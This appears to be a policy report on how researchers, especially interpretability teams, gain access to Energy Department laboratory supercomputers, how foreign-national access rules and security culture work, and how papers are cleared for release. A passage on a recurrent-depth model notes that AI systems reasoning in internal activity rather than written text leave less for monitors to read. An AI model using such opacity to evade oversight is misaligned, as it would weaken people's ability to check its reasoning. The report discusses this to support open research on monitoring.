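Livermore's El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, is classified. The three weapons laboratories share it, and the NNSA's computing programme divides its time among projects that support the stockpile. Users need security clearances and an approved purpose, so there is no public competition for time. Before the machine began classified work in 2025, outsiders could briefly use it. A team from Livermore, the University of Texas at Austin and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography did so for a tsunami-warning system, which won that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

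Tuolumne, a Livermore machine with the same kind of processors as El Capitan, remains unclassified. It is about a tenth of El Capitan's size but has roughly 30% of Frontier's theoretical speed for AI training. At 30% efficiency, it could train the 7-billion-parameter model in about nine hours. Livermore allocates time on its unclassified machines largely through internal competitions, in which a staff member leads each proposal and can bring in outside collaborators. Los Alamos has a similar institutional programme, with unclassified machines such as Chicoma, and Sandia provides unclassified clusters for its staff and their partners.

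An interpretability team would mainly need to find a Livermore or Los Alamos scientist willing to lead the application. That scientist would need the laboratory's support, which the laboratory could refuse if the work did not suit its mission. A team that succeeded might wait less than it would for INCITE and face fewer competitors, but it would depend on that scientist staying at the laboratory and remaining interested.

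Researchers without clearances lost access to Venado, one of Los Alamos's best machines for AI, when the laboratory moved it to a classified network in August 2025. Los Alamos had inaugurated Venado in 2024 for AI and scientific research, and in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on it for scientists from all three weapons laboratories. The move to the classified network let staff use the models on secret problems without sending those problems to OpenAI's own computers.

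Los Alamos could be an unusually good place to study a closed model because it has OpenAI's models on site. But staff could examine a model's parameters, alter the model or publish its failures only if the agreement with OpenAI allowed it, and they would first have to move any results off a classified system.

### A model trained across the divide

Scientists at the weapons laboratories can also compete for time on Office of Science supercomputers. Livermore and Sandia staff lead four of the 2026 INCITE projects, on subjects such as fusion materials and the atmosphere. One such collaboration, in AI, produced an unusual language model that anyone can study.

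*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on Frontier with computing time from INCITE. The team came mainly from the University of Maryland, Livermore and research institutes in Tübingen, Germany. Laboratory-directed research money supported Livermore's contribution. The team released the trained parameters and the code.

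Most language models pass each token through their layers once, but the recurrent-depth model passes it through the same block of layers as many times as the user chooses. More repetitions give the model more computation for a hard problem without making it write out intermediate steps. The team trained the 3.5-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens, varying the number of repetitions so that it would learn to work with different amounts of computation. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more repetitions, although the gains levelled off sooner on easy tests than on hard ones.

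The team used 4,096 of Frontier's processors, or 512 nodes, and processed between 1 million and 1.2 million tokens a second. At that rate, the main run would have taken about 100,000 node-hours. The six-operations rule would predict only about 10,000 for a model of this size, because it assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token, whereas this model ran its repeated layers many times.

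The design matters for safety because some ways of monitoring AI rely on reading a model's written reasoning. A model that reasons more in its internal activity leaves less to read. Geiping and colleagues examined that activity and found that it sometimes settled on a fixed point and sometimes moved in loops, for example on tokens that mattered to an arithmetic problem. Since the model is open, other researchers can test those findings or look for better ways to monitor such systems.

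The project was research on a new kind of model, not a safety study, and its results posed no obvious problem for any of its sponsors. But it shows that staff at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, can work with a university and a foreign institute on an open-weight model if they use a suitable machine. The Office of Science supplied the computer, and Livermore contributed some of the expertise.

### New machines, and who comes first

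Both kinds of laboratory are adding supercomputers. A 2026 presentation by the DOE Office of Science lists six machines planned for Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley. Los Alamos announced two of its own in October 2025. The dates below come from the announcements, and such dates often slip.

| Machine | Laboratory | Planned start | Likely first claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 2026 | Energy Department and AMD, especially for AI |
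| Equinox | Argonne | 2026 | Energy Department and its partners, Oracle and NVIDIA |
| Solstice | Argonne | After Equinox | The same partners |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Late 2026 | Office of Science research |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | 2028 or 2029 | Science projects, including Genesis |
| ALCF-4 | Argonne | Late 2020s | Science projects, including Genesis |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Late 2027 | Classified stockpile work |
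| Vision | Los Alamos | About 2027 | Unclassified work by the laboratory and its partners |

Doudna, Discovery and ALCF-4 will replace machines that outside researchers already use, so the existing competitions for computing time will probably continue on them. Vision could restore some of the unclassified capacity that Los Alamos lost when it moved Venado to classified work, but a university team would probably still need a partner at the laboratory.

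Access to Lux, Equinox and Solstice is harder to predict, because companies are helping to pay for them. When the department announced the AMD partnership, it said the company and the government would share the computing power. Solstice is due to have 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell processors, giving it roughly 15 times Frontier's theoretical speed for AI training. Independent researchers would gain a great deal if the public share of such a machine went through INCITE. But if most of the machine's time went to Genesis projects and the companies' own work, those researchers could get a shrinking share of the department's AI computing even as the total grew.

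The presentation suggests that Genesis will have its own process for granting access to its computers. Its computing platform includes a system for allocating time, and a group of experts from across the department is planning how to vet users. The consortium building AI models for the mission has teams for model evaluation and "safety and security". Those teams might get time on the new machines without entering a public competition, but they would be testing the programme's own models.

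## Who is allowed in, and the security culture behind the rules

Researchers without US citizenship who win time on a supercomputer still need the host laboratory's permission to log in, as they would to work there or visit a colleague. Since April 2025, the law has barred the weapons laboratories from admitting most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These rules matter for AI research because students on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science.

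### The order on foreign access

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), or Order 142.3C, governs unclassified work at both kinds of laboratory. The department issued it on 31 March 2026 to replace a 2021 version. Access means entering a site or using the department's information or technology, even remotely. A foreign national is anyone without US citizenship, so the rules apply to green card holders but not to people who hold both US and another citizenship.

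How closely a person is checked depends mainly on their country. The department keeps a list of sensitive countries and classes some of them, including China and Russia, as "countries of risk". A person can be connected to a country of risk by birth, citizenship or employer. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai therefore faces the same checks as a Chinese citizen, and so does a French engineer who works for a Chinese university.

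The laboratory enters each request in a central database, explaining what the person will do, where, and which of the department's programmes will benefit. For anyone from a country of risk, the department's counterintelligence office asks other government agencies whether they have information on the person. The laboratory must wait for the result of this "indices check", which is valid for two years. The department's local office can then leave the decision to the laboratory's director, if the director is a US citizen.

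The department's Risk Matrix lists emerging technologies that it wants to protect but that classification and export controls do not already cover. When someone from a country of risk seeks access to a restricted area on the list, the department's local office must first agree to pursue the request. If it does, the laboratory explains in writing how the access would benefit the United States, and intelligence officers carry out a deeper background check. The request then passes through senior officials in Washington to an under secretary, who decides. The matrix is separate from the order, so an AI team has to ask its laboratory whether its project falls in a restricted area.

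Two exemptions help open research. People doing research under a user agreement at an Office of Science facility, such as Oak Ridge's computing centre, are exempt from the Risk Matrix review but not from the order's other checks. The weapons laboratories have no such exemption. The second exemption lets foreign collaborators receive information without approval if it is already public, or if the team has documented that it will publish it, as long as the subject is not sensitive. An interpretability team at Berkeley could probably use this exemption to share its data with a co-author in Beijing. Sensitive subjects include weaknesses in computer systems, so a study of how to attack an AI system that the government uses might not qualify.

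### The ban at the weapons laboratories

Section 4.n of the order bars citizens and agents of the four covered foreign nations from every facility at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, except areas open to the public. Officials cannot approve exceptions through the order's ordinary procedures. Entry requires a waiver, for which the Secretary of Energy or the head of the NNSA must certify to Congress that the visit is in the national security interest.

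The ban comes from the defence act for fiscal 2025 and took effect on 15 April 2025. Its current text, which Congress enacted in December 2025, appears in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*. The statute is narrower than the order because it covers only facilities that directly support the NNSA's work and lets the department admit permanent residents of any citizenship. Section 4.n of the order contains neither exception, so a Livermore manager who followed its wording would turn away a Chinese citizen with a green card, even though the statute would let the laboratory admit them.

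For a waiver, the statute requires the department to send its certification at least 30 days before the visitor arrives. The department must confirm that the visitor will see nothing classified, that it has consulted other agencies about the risks, and that the background check found no unreported ties to a covered nation's military or intelligence services.

### One student, three applications

Suppose a Chinese citizen is studying for a doctorate in interpretability at a US university. She wants to use Frontier at Oak Ridge, take a job at Argonne in an area the Risk Matrix restricts, and spend a summer at Livermore.

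Oak Ridge is the easiest of the three. Once her team has won computer time, she can apply for access under a user agreement. She must complete a questionnaire covering her education, ten years of employment, all her publications and co-authors, and the journals she has reviewed for. It also covers money from the Chinese government in the past seven years, any military or intelligence service, and relatives who work for the Chinese state. If the indices check raises no problem and Oak Ridge approves, she can log in from her university for up to two years, provided her immigration status lasts that long. Her request does not have to go to an under secretary.

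An Iranian classmate would need higher-level approval for the same computer time. Because the State Department lists Iran as a state sponsor of terrorism, the Secretary of Energy, the deputy secretary or an under secretary would have to approve a first request from an Iranian without a green card.

The Chinese student needs the full Risk Matrix review because the user exemption does not cover the job at Argonne. Laboratories can sometimes consult counterintelligence officers instead of running an indices check, which is quicker, but not for a job applicant. If an under secretary approved her, she could do the research but could not host visitors from any country on the sensitive list. She would also need a waiver to supervise a colleague who held a security clearance. Argonne could normally approve her itself for a job outside the restricted areas.

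At Livermore, the ban would apply unless the NNSA certified to Congress that a student's summer project served the national security interest. Few managers would seek that certification for a ten-week post. Her best alternative would be to stay at her university and work with a Livermore scientist on data they intended to publish.

A green card would make little difference at Oak Ridge or Argonne, where she would still count as a national of a country of risk. At Livermore, it would exempt her from the statutory ban but may not exempt her from the order's version. US citizenship would exempt her from these rules at all three laboratories.

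It is less clear whether the ban would stop her from using an unclassified Livermore computer remotely. The statute forbids admitting people to physical areas, while section 4.n forbids "access" to facilities. Even if the ban doesn't cover remote use, she would need ordinary approval to log in.

### How the checks affect hiring

Berkeley Lab (2026) asks its staff to allow 60 days for reviews of people from sensitive countries, and finds that many take almost that long. Congress has recommended that the government finish background reviews for visitors to the weapons laboratories within 15 days, but the recommendation does not cover Berkeley.

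An on-site job interview counts as a visit and needs its own approval, so a candidate may go through the approval process before receiving an offer. The laboratory can then make a conditional offer while the department reviews the appointment. Remote employees must also pass this review. Foreign staff undergo another review every two years and can lose their jobs if they fail.

Approval at Berkeley does not carry over to other laboratories, so a Chinese researcher there would need a new approval to spend a week with colleagues at Argonne. Since late 2025 the department has required some approvals before people start that it used to allow afterwards. AI companies can often make an offer and bring someone in within weeks, so a laboratory could lose good candidates because of the delay even if it eventually approved nearly all of them.

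### Clearances, fences and polygraphs

Order 142.3C covers only unclassified access. To see nuclear weapons secrets, a person generally needs US citizenship, a job that requires the information, and a clearance from the department. The two main clearances are L, for less sensitive material, and Q, which can give access to top-secret weapons information. Investigators check an applicant's past, finances and foreign contacts, which can take months.

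Most permanent technical staff at the weapons laboratories hold a clearance. New employees can begin on unclassified work while they wait for a clearance, but many jobs eventually require one. Few people at Berkeley need a clearance. At Oak Ridge and Argonne, the share of staff who need one depends on how much classified work each division does.

All the laboratories control entry, to different degrees. A property protection area has boundaries and badge checks to protect government equipment, and people without clearances can work there. Classified work takes place in more restricted areas, where people generally need a clearance or an escort. Sandia's main site is inside Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, so visitors must first get onto the base. Livermore has an open campus beside its main site for unclassified work with outsiders. The statutory ban might not apply to a project there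 that was unrelated to the NNSA's mission, although the order's broader wording could still deter managers.

Polygraphs are much less common than clearances. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying produces a measurable reaction. The department uses the test mainly for people in intelligence, counterintelligence and some highly sensitive programmes. Some staff at the weapons laboratories must take it, and people in intelligence work at Oak Ridge may have to as well. A researcher doing open science at Berkeley is very unlikely to have to take one.

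The National Research Council explained the main weakness of mass screening in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test considerably more accurate than the evidence justified. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 innocent people. Only one in about 200 of those who failed would be a spy:

8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5%

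Examiners could reduce the false alarms to about 40 by requiring a stronger reaction before failing anyone, but then eight of the ten spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for screening employees at the laboratories. The department at first proposed to keep its programme largely unchanged, but in 2006 it narrowed who had to take the test.

### The scandal that created the NNSA

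Much of the weapons laboratories' present security culture dates from 1999. In the mid-1990s, American intelligence officers obtained a Chinese document describing features of the W88, an advanced American warhead. Investigators looking for the source eventually focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born US citizen who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos.

The laboratory dismissed Lee in March 1999, two days after *The New York Times* reported on the suspected leak. Investigators then found that he had copied large amounts of weapons-design software and data from the classified network to an unclassified one and onto portable tapes. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, none of them for espionage.

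Lee spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker apologised to him and said the officials responsible for his detention had "embarrassed our entire nation". In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks about him.

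The case supported both sides of the argument. Lee had seriously broken the security rules, and Los Alamos had failed to notice for years, but the government never proved that he gave secrets to China. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said that investigators had singled Lee out largely because of his ethnicity. A polygraph test in December 1998 did not settle the matter, because examiners working for the department judged that Lee had passed and the FBI later disputed their reading.

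In June 1999 a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The panel praised the laboratories' research but blamed lax security on both managers in Washington and scientists who resisted controls. It called the Energy Department a dysfunctional bureaucracy "incapable of reforming itself" and recommended giving the weapons programme to a much more independent agency. Congress largely took that advice and created the NNSA in the defence act it passed that autumn. The agency opened on 1 March 2000.

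The same act expanded the use of polygraphs and required background reviews for people from sensitive countries visiting the weapons laboratories. The 2025 ban builds on those visitor rules. The Office of Science laboratories also tightened their procedures, but Congress did not place them under the new agency.

### Trust and recruitment after 1999

More embarrassments followed at Los Alamos. In 2000 two computer drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared and turned up behind a photocopier. In 2004 the director suspended most of the laboratory's work, some of it for months, after an inventory suggested that two classified disks were missing. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had made a record-keeping error.

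The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) found that trust between the NNSA and its laboratories had broken down, partly because of earlier failures in safety and security. Officials had responded with detailed oversight, which slowed experiments and took scientists away from research. The NNSA was supposed to give the weapons programme clear management, but by then federal supervisors were checking work that the laboratories' own managers had already checked.

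A separate study by the council the same year found that the science was generally good, so tight security had not prevented strong research. Security may still have affected who was willing to work at the weapons laboratories. During the Lee case, some Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply there. More recently, the National Academies found in *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) that the laboratories were struggling to recruit and keep computing specialists. Higher pay at technology companies explains part of the problem, but a rule that excludes many foreign graduates makes it harder to solve.

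For a safety team, the security culture matters as well as the formal rules. A manager at a weapons laboratory who admits the wrong person can end up before Congress, but is unlikely to be punished for turning away a good researcher. Managers therefore have a strong reason to read unclear rules strictly, including when they decide whether to admit permanent residents, whom the order does not address.

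### Pressure to close the open laboratories

Some members of Congress want to extend the ban to all 17 laboratories. *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (Ambrose, 2024) describes an early attempt, a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee approved unanimously. It would have excluded citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from every laboratory unless they had permanent residence or a waiver. The House preferred a narrower ban at the weapons laboratories, and Congress enacted a version of it in December 2024.

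The Genesis Mission revived the broader proposal. In January 2026, ten Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from every laboratory's sites, information and technology. They wrote that about 3,200 had been approved for access in fiscal 2024, not counting permanent residents (Office of Senator James Lankford, *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*).

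Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee followed with a U.S. Senate (2026) letter on 23 June. They gave these approximate figures for Chinese nationals at the laboratories in fiscal 2025:

| Type of access | Number |
|---|---|
| Short-term visits | 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | 1,300 |
| Employment | 2,100 |
| Use of research facilities, in person or remotely | More than 5,000 occasions |

The senators argued that the department had not substantially reduced China's presence. The published counts are not enough to test that claim because they measure different things. Ambrose reported that about 40,000 foreigners received access in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 citizens of China and Russia. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) cited 28,028 Chinese visits over three years, but one person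 can make several visits or use a facility many times. The 2025 figures also combine open and weapons laboratories, and the ban applied for less than six months of that year. They do not show how many people worked on AI or on anything secret.

Cotton's main proposal, the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, would bar visitors and longer-term "assignees" from the five countries in the 2024 Senate proposal, but exempt permanent residents. A July draft of the House version, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers access to information and technology as well as premises. It would also end existing approvals on the day it became law. Unless she had a green card, the student in the earlier example would lose her Frontier account, even if she had never been to Tennessee.

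The Energy Secretary could grant a waiver after consulting the department's intelligence chief and a senior FBI official. Congress would receive an explanation of each waiver within 30 days, according to *Congressman Pat Harrigan Introduces GATE Act to Protect U.S. National Laboratories* (Office of Congressman Pat Harrigan, 2026). This process would be manageable for a few distinguished visitors but very slow for hundreds of students.

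The Senate version of the GATE Act went to committee in March 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *GATE Act of 2025*. AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the House version as introduced on 13 August, with no further action by late that month.

Other proposals would pressure the laboratories through their funding. *Congresswoman Tenney Introduces No Hostile ONLOOKERS Act to Protect America's National Laboratories* (Office of Congresswoman Claudia Tenney, 2026) describes a July bill to stop intelligence agencies from funding research at any laboratory that admits visitors or assignees from countries of risk. An agency could make an exception only if it certified that there was no risk of foreign spying, which few officials could honestly promise. The House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 contains a similar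 restriction, according to ExecutiveGov.

Such a rule would affect Oak Ridge much more than Berkeley because Oak Ridge has a growing classified computing business. Oak Ridge might have to choose between its intelligence customers and its Chinese users.

In June, Representative Austin Scott proposed a harsher penalty in an amendment to the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would cut off all Energy Department money for a laboratory that admitted visitors from certain countries to non-public areas. Laboratory employees and permanent residents would be exempt. Because the amendment concerns admission to physical areas, it might also not apply to people who use the supercomputers remotely.

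### The security case and the scientists' reply

The senators base their case partly on doubts about vetting. They argue that the department's counterintelligence office cannot keep up with the number of Chinese applicants, and that the Chinese government hides its links to researchers. Even someone with no such links could come under pressure later. Cotton and Lee cite China's National Intelligence Law, which they say obliges citizens to help the intelligence services wherever they live. Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches abroad, but the Chinese government can also put pressure on a researcher through relatives in China.

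There is evidence that China has benefited from people who worked at the laboratories. The security company Strider Technologies reported in *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to support research programmes there, some of them military. Many had done unclassified work, and returning home is not a crime. But even without stealing a document, a scientist can leave an open laboratory with skills, contacts and unpublished knowledge of failed experiments.

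Defenders of foreign access doubt that a general ban is a good remedy. In 2024 the Energy Department warned that the Senate's proposal would significantly affect its laboratories and American competitiveness. The Biden White House objected even to the narrower ban, arguing that existing screening already protected secrets and that the ban would hinder talks with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of weapons. Congress partly addressed the last objection by exempting certain exchanges under international agreements from the current law.

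Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that AI laboratories can protect national security and still recruit the best foreign researchers if they vet people according to risk. Order 142.3C already works roughly this way at the Office of Science laboratories, with closer review of restricted technologies than of ordinary ones. The approach depends on having enough investigators, and the senators doubt that there are enough. Adding investigators would address their complaint about numbers, but not their fear that a government could pressure someone who has already passed a background check.

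A long-standing federal policy also supports the scientists' position. In a 1985 directive, which the department lists among the references for its order, President Reagan stated that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If research needed protection for national security, the government should classify it. The Risk Matrix departs somewhat from that approach by limiting who can take part in certain unclassified research.

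A ban based on citizenship would also miss some threats. Wen Ho Lee was an American citizen with a clearance, so neither the 2025 ban nor the GATE Act would have kept him out of Los Alamos. Suspicion can drive away people the laboratories want to keep. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed more than 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research. The respondents were not laboratory staff and chose to answer, so the figure may not apply to Argonne or Berkeley, but those laboratories recruit from the same universities.

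The security benefit of a ban depends on the project. A foreign government would gain little from access to an interpretability study of an open-weight model, because it could download the model and read the results later, while excluding Chinese researchers could deprive the team of some of its best candidates. The security case is much stronger for a study that needs a company's private model parameters, and stronger still for a test of whether a model reveals nuclear weapons knowledge. A laboratory can restrict those projects individually under the present rules, whereas the GATE Act would apply the same exclusion to all three.

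## How a research paper is cleared for publication

Researchers need their laboratory's approval before they submit a paper to a journal or post it online. In this release review, the laboratory checks for classified, controlled or proprietary content. At Los Alamos the review can involve specialists in nuclear secrecy, while at Berkeley the authors' own scientific division does much of the checking.

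### The 1985 directive

President Reagan's 1985 policy on fundamental research, National Security Decision Directive 189, covers both Office of Science and NNSA laboratories. His administration issued it after several years of argument over whether the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from open American science. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. This definition excludes proprietary research and industrial design and production. Agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research unless a law provides for the restriction.

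An interpretability study of an open-weight model fits that definition equally well at Livermore and at Berkeley. But the directive is a statement of policy, and it makes a broad exception for restrictions set by law. Export-control law restricts some unclassified technical data, and the Atomic Energy Act restricts some unclassified information about nuclear facilities and materials. The directive also does little for a team that has accepted a company's confidential information, because it does not cover proprietary research.

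### What Order 241.1D changed

The Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management*, or Order 241.1D, governs how both kinds of laboratory release their results. The department approved it on 5 August 2026 to replace Order 241.1C of October 2024. It covers papers, technical reports, data and software. Laboratories must check that these comply with the rules on secrecy, export control and intellectual property, and make them available to the Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), which runs the department's public archive.

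The 2024 order required peer-reviewed papers to be free to read "without any embargo or delay after publication", according to OSTI's *DOE O 241.1C Requirements and Guidance*. Authors could comply by depositing the accepted manuscript, without paying a journal for open access. The new order still requires immediate release, but it defines "immediately" as "as soon as practicable following publication" and allows for practical constraints. The department cannot penalise a contractor for delays caused by those constraints.

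The new order also refers to the "zero-embargo standard" in the department's public access plan, so journals should not be able to bring back the one-year wait the department used to allow. Free access on the day of publication is therefore still an aim, but no longer a firm deadline. The change matters little in AI, where most researchers post their papers online before a journal or conference accepts them.

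The two versions also differ on the Risk Matrix, the department's list of sensitive unclassified research areas. The 2024 order required laboratories to include "review and approval steps" for restricted topics and to notify the department before publication. The new order keeps the notice requirement but mentions only "notification or coordination", with no approval step. The notice goes to the office that funded the research and the office that oversees the laboratory. A Los Alamos team funded by the Office of Science would have to notify both that office and the NNSA if its topic was restricted. The order gives neither office an explicit veto, but both would have a chance to object before the paper appeared.

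Under Order 241.1D, a project's data plan should explain how outsiders could validate and replicate the results, even if the data stay private. That would help safety research done in the open. But a plan can limit sharing to protect business secrets, security or American competitiveness, and a cautious manager could use those grounds to withhold a great deal.

The order does not require a team to write up everything it finds, and its definition of scientific and technical information excludes drafts and preliminary results. If a laboratory quietly abandoned an embarrassing study, it might have nothing to deposit unless the sponsor had asked for a report.

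The order binds the laboratories through their operating contracts, so after a revision, a contractor must follow the old version until the department amends its contract. Two laboratories could therefore work under different versions for some time. The NNSA's head can also set separate policies for the weapons laboratories unless the Energy Secretary objects.

### A manuscript at Los Alamos

A Los Alamos team that had finished the interpretability study would submit the paper through an online system, RASSTI (Review and Approval System for Scientific and Technical Information). *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles* (Templeton, 2021) describes the steps for one unit's web articles, and research papers go through the same system. The author uploads the text and states where it will appear, who paid for the work, whether it contains anything patentable and whether it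 came from a research agreement with a company.

The author also names two reviewers, a derivative classifier and a line manager, who cannot be the same person. A derivative classifier compares documents with the government's classification guides, which list what information is secret. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) describes them as almost always senior scientists or engineers. They need a Q clearance, must pass a test and recertify every two years, and may review only the subjects assigned to them. They volunteer for the job alongside their own research, so a busy classifier can delay a paper without objecting to it.

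A classifier must base a decision on a reasonable reading of the guides and may not declare something secret just because it seems dangerous. Classifiers must also consider what readers could infer from a document. Two unclassified facts can become classified when an author combines them in a particular way. The handbook's term for this is classification by association. A large collection of harmless facts can also become classified because of how someone has selected or arranged it. This is classification by compilation, which requires either a specific entry in a guide or a decision by a more senior official.

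After the classifier and the manager approve the paper, it goes to the laboratory's Classification Office, where full-time analysts review technical material in potentially classified subjects before it is made public. Other staff must handle export control, because derivative classifiers have no authority over it. Patent staff may want to file an application before publication, since publishing an invention can forfeit patent rights in many countries. If the paper passes, the Classification Office gives it an LA-UR ("Los Alamos unlimited release") number, and the team can send it anywhere.

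Some papers can skip the classification review. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Designated Unclassified Subject Areas (DUSAs)* (1995) listed fields in which authors could certify for themselves that a paper contained nothing sensitive. These included human genome research, geothermal energy and particle accelerators, but not computing. Los Alamos may have since added an area that covers AI research. Under the 1995 rules, authors could not self-certify anything proprietary, export-controlled or derived from classified work, and they had to request a full review if they had any doubt. Authors who wrongly certified a paper could lose the right to use the exemption and receive a security infraction.

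### Papers that stay restricted

A Los Alamos paper that fails the test for unlimited release may receive an LA-CP number instead. *Public Releasability of Technical Information* (Collins, 1996) explains that "CP" originally stood for "Classified Publication". The laboratory later changed the meaning to "Controlled Publication" to include unclassified work that it wanted to restrict. An outsider therefore cannot tell from an LA-CP number whether the paper contains a nuclear secret or, for example, a company's commercial data.

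Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. Collins found that Los Alamos had marked some reports with local labels such as "Limited access" without recording why or setting an expiry date. Before releasing these reports, librarians had to find an author still at the laboratory or ask the Classification Office.

An author who disagrees with a classification can first ask the classifier to reconsider, then appeal to the Classification Office, and then to the department's own Office of Classification. Authors can also go straight to the department. The handbook forbids retaliation against anyone who brings a challenge. Approval is not always final. After a classifier cleared an article by the political scientist James Doyle and he published it, Los Alamos decided that it was classified.

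These appeals cover only classification, so they would not help an author whose line manager failed to approve a paper. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Web Policies* says that the laboratory "strongly supports academic freedom and a researcher's right to publish", but a manager still has to approve the work.

### Livermore and Sandia

Livermore's published instructions for software describe a similar process. *Releasing Open Source Software at the Lab* (Lee) lists four groups that review code before release: a derivative classifier, the directorate that funded the work, the office that handles partnerships with companies, and the office responsible for classification and export control. Code that passes carries an LLNL-CODE number. Livermore has released nearly 700 software packages, so these checks have not prevented a lot of open work. But the directorate that funded a study would also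 have a say in releasing the study's code, which could be awkward if the code revealed a fault in that directorate's own AI.

Sandia National Laboratories requires a formal review of anything intended for a public or uncontrolled audience, including material for Congress, according to its *Initial Security Briefing* (2025). Its older *Export Control Training Scenario* (2013) lists checks by derivative classifiers, the classification office and line managers, as well as checks on intellectual property, partnerships and exports. Approved documents were designated "Unclassified Unlimited Release". Under the 2013 policy, Sandia treated all technical information as export-controlled until a review found that it could be public. Berkeley, by contrast, assumes by default that staff can share what they produce.

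### A manuscript at Berkeley

At Berkeley, the same interpretability paper would first go to the authors' division, perhaps computing or applied mathematics. Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* (2011) calls for researchers to seek internal review throughout a project, mainly to protect the quality and integrity of the science. Each division sets its own procedure, and authors must complete it before submitting the paper to a journal.

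The authors also file the paper with the laboratory's publications staff. Berkeley Lab says this is done to provide public access, meet copyright obligations and look for possible patents. A team issuing the work as a technical report can get a report number automatically through a web form. At Los Alamos, a number shows that reviewers have approved the paper for release, but at Berkeley it mainly helps people find the report.

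Berkeley can work this way because it has no classified research on site that could leak into a paper. Its authors still have to follow export-control law, protect other people's confidential information and notify the department about restricted Risk Matrix topics. Authors and their division bear much of the responsibility for spotting such problems. Other Office of Science laboratories have their own procedures. SLAC, for instance, asks authors to file a copy before they post a paper online.

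Leaders of a Berkeley division could also delay a paper because they disliked its findings, and they could use scientific review as a respectable reason to ask for more work. But the authors would need approval from fewer offices than at Los Alamos, and they could show the paper to scientists elsewhere without first proving that it contained no secrets.

### How long it takes, and how much gets through

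The 1995 Los Alamos guide gives three days as the normal time for a classification review. That figure is more than thirty years old and excludes time spent waiting for a manager or negotiating with a company.

Staff shortages have since strained the system. In 2019 Diana Hollis, a classification analyst about to retire, warned the laboratory's leaders that Los Alamos was losing classification experts faster than it could replace them, as Del Mauro (2023) recounts in *Protecting the enterprise*. The laboratory put her in charge of the office, and she hired a new team. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022) reports that department reviewers found the office understaffed in 2017 and 2019 but adequately staffed by August 2021.

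The release numbers give a rough idea of the workload. Sinkula's handbook, issued on 23 February 2018, is LA-UR-18-21417, and Templeton's guide, issued on 18 November 2021, is LA-UR-21-31475. If the count restarts at 20,000 each January, as it appears to, Los Alamos was assigning roughly 10,000 to 13,000 numbers a year, or 40 to 50 every working day. That total includes slides and staff handbooks as well as research papers. At that volume most reviews are probably routine, but the total does not show how many papers the reviewers changed, delayed or refused.

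### What a company can keep out of a paper

A company that gives a laboratory special access to a closed model usually requires a confidentiality agreement. The agreement defines what the researchers must keep secret, which could include the model's parameters, its training data, the existence of unreleased versions and some of the model's answers. It normally gives the company time to read a draft before publication, often a month or two.

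Some agreements let the company remove only its own confidential information from the draft, and the team can publish everything else when the review period ends. Others require the company's consent to publish at all, so the company could block a finding because it was embarrassing, without having to identify any trade secret in the paper.

Federal law also lets a company and a laboratory delay publication of some results from a cooperative research and development agreement. They can keep results confidential for up to five years if the results would have counted as commercial secrets had a private company produced them. A measurement of how often a model deceives its users might not qualify, but the company could argue that the technique used to make it does.

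Such terms apply equally to Berkeley and Los Alamos. Release reviewers at either laboratory would enforce the agreement their institution had signed, so a team has to secure its right to publish before the work starts. The laboratory could insist on a short review period and a narrow list of technical details that the company may remove. It could also ask for a sentence in the paper disclosing any removals, so that readers would know the account was incomplete.

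A team that uses a company's model through an ordinary customer account generally does not have to show its paper to the company. But customer terms commonly forbid attempts to extract a model's parameters, and the company can close the account.

### The rule against commenting on public secrets

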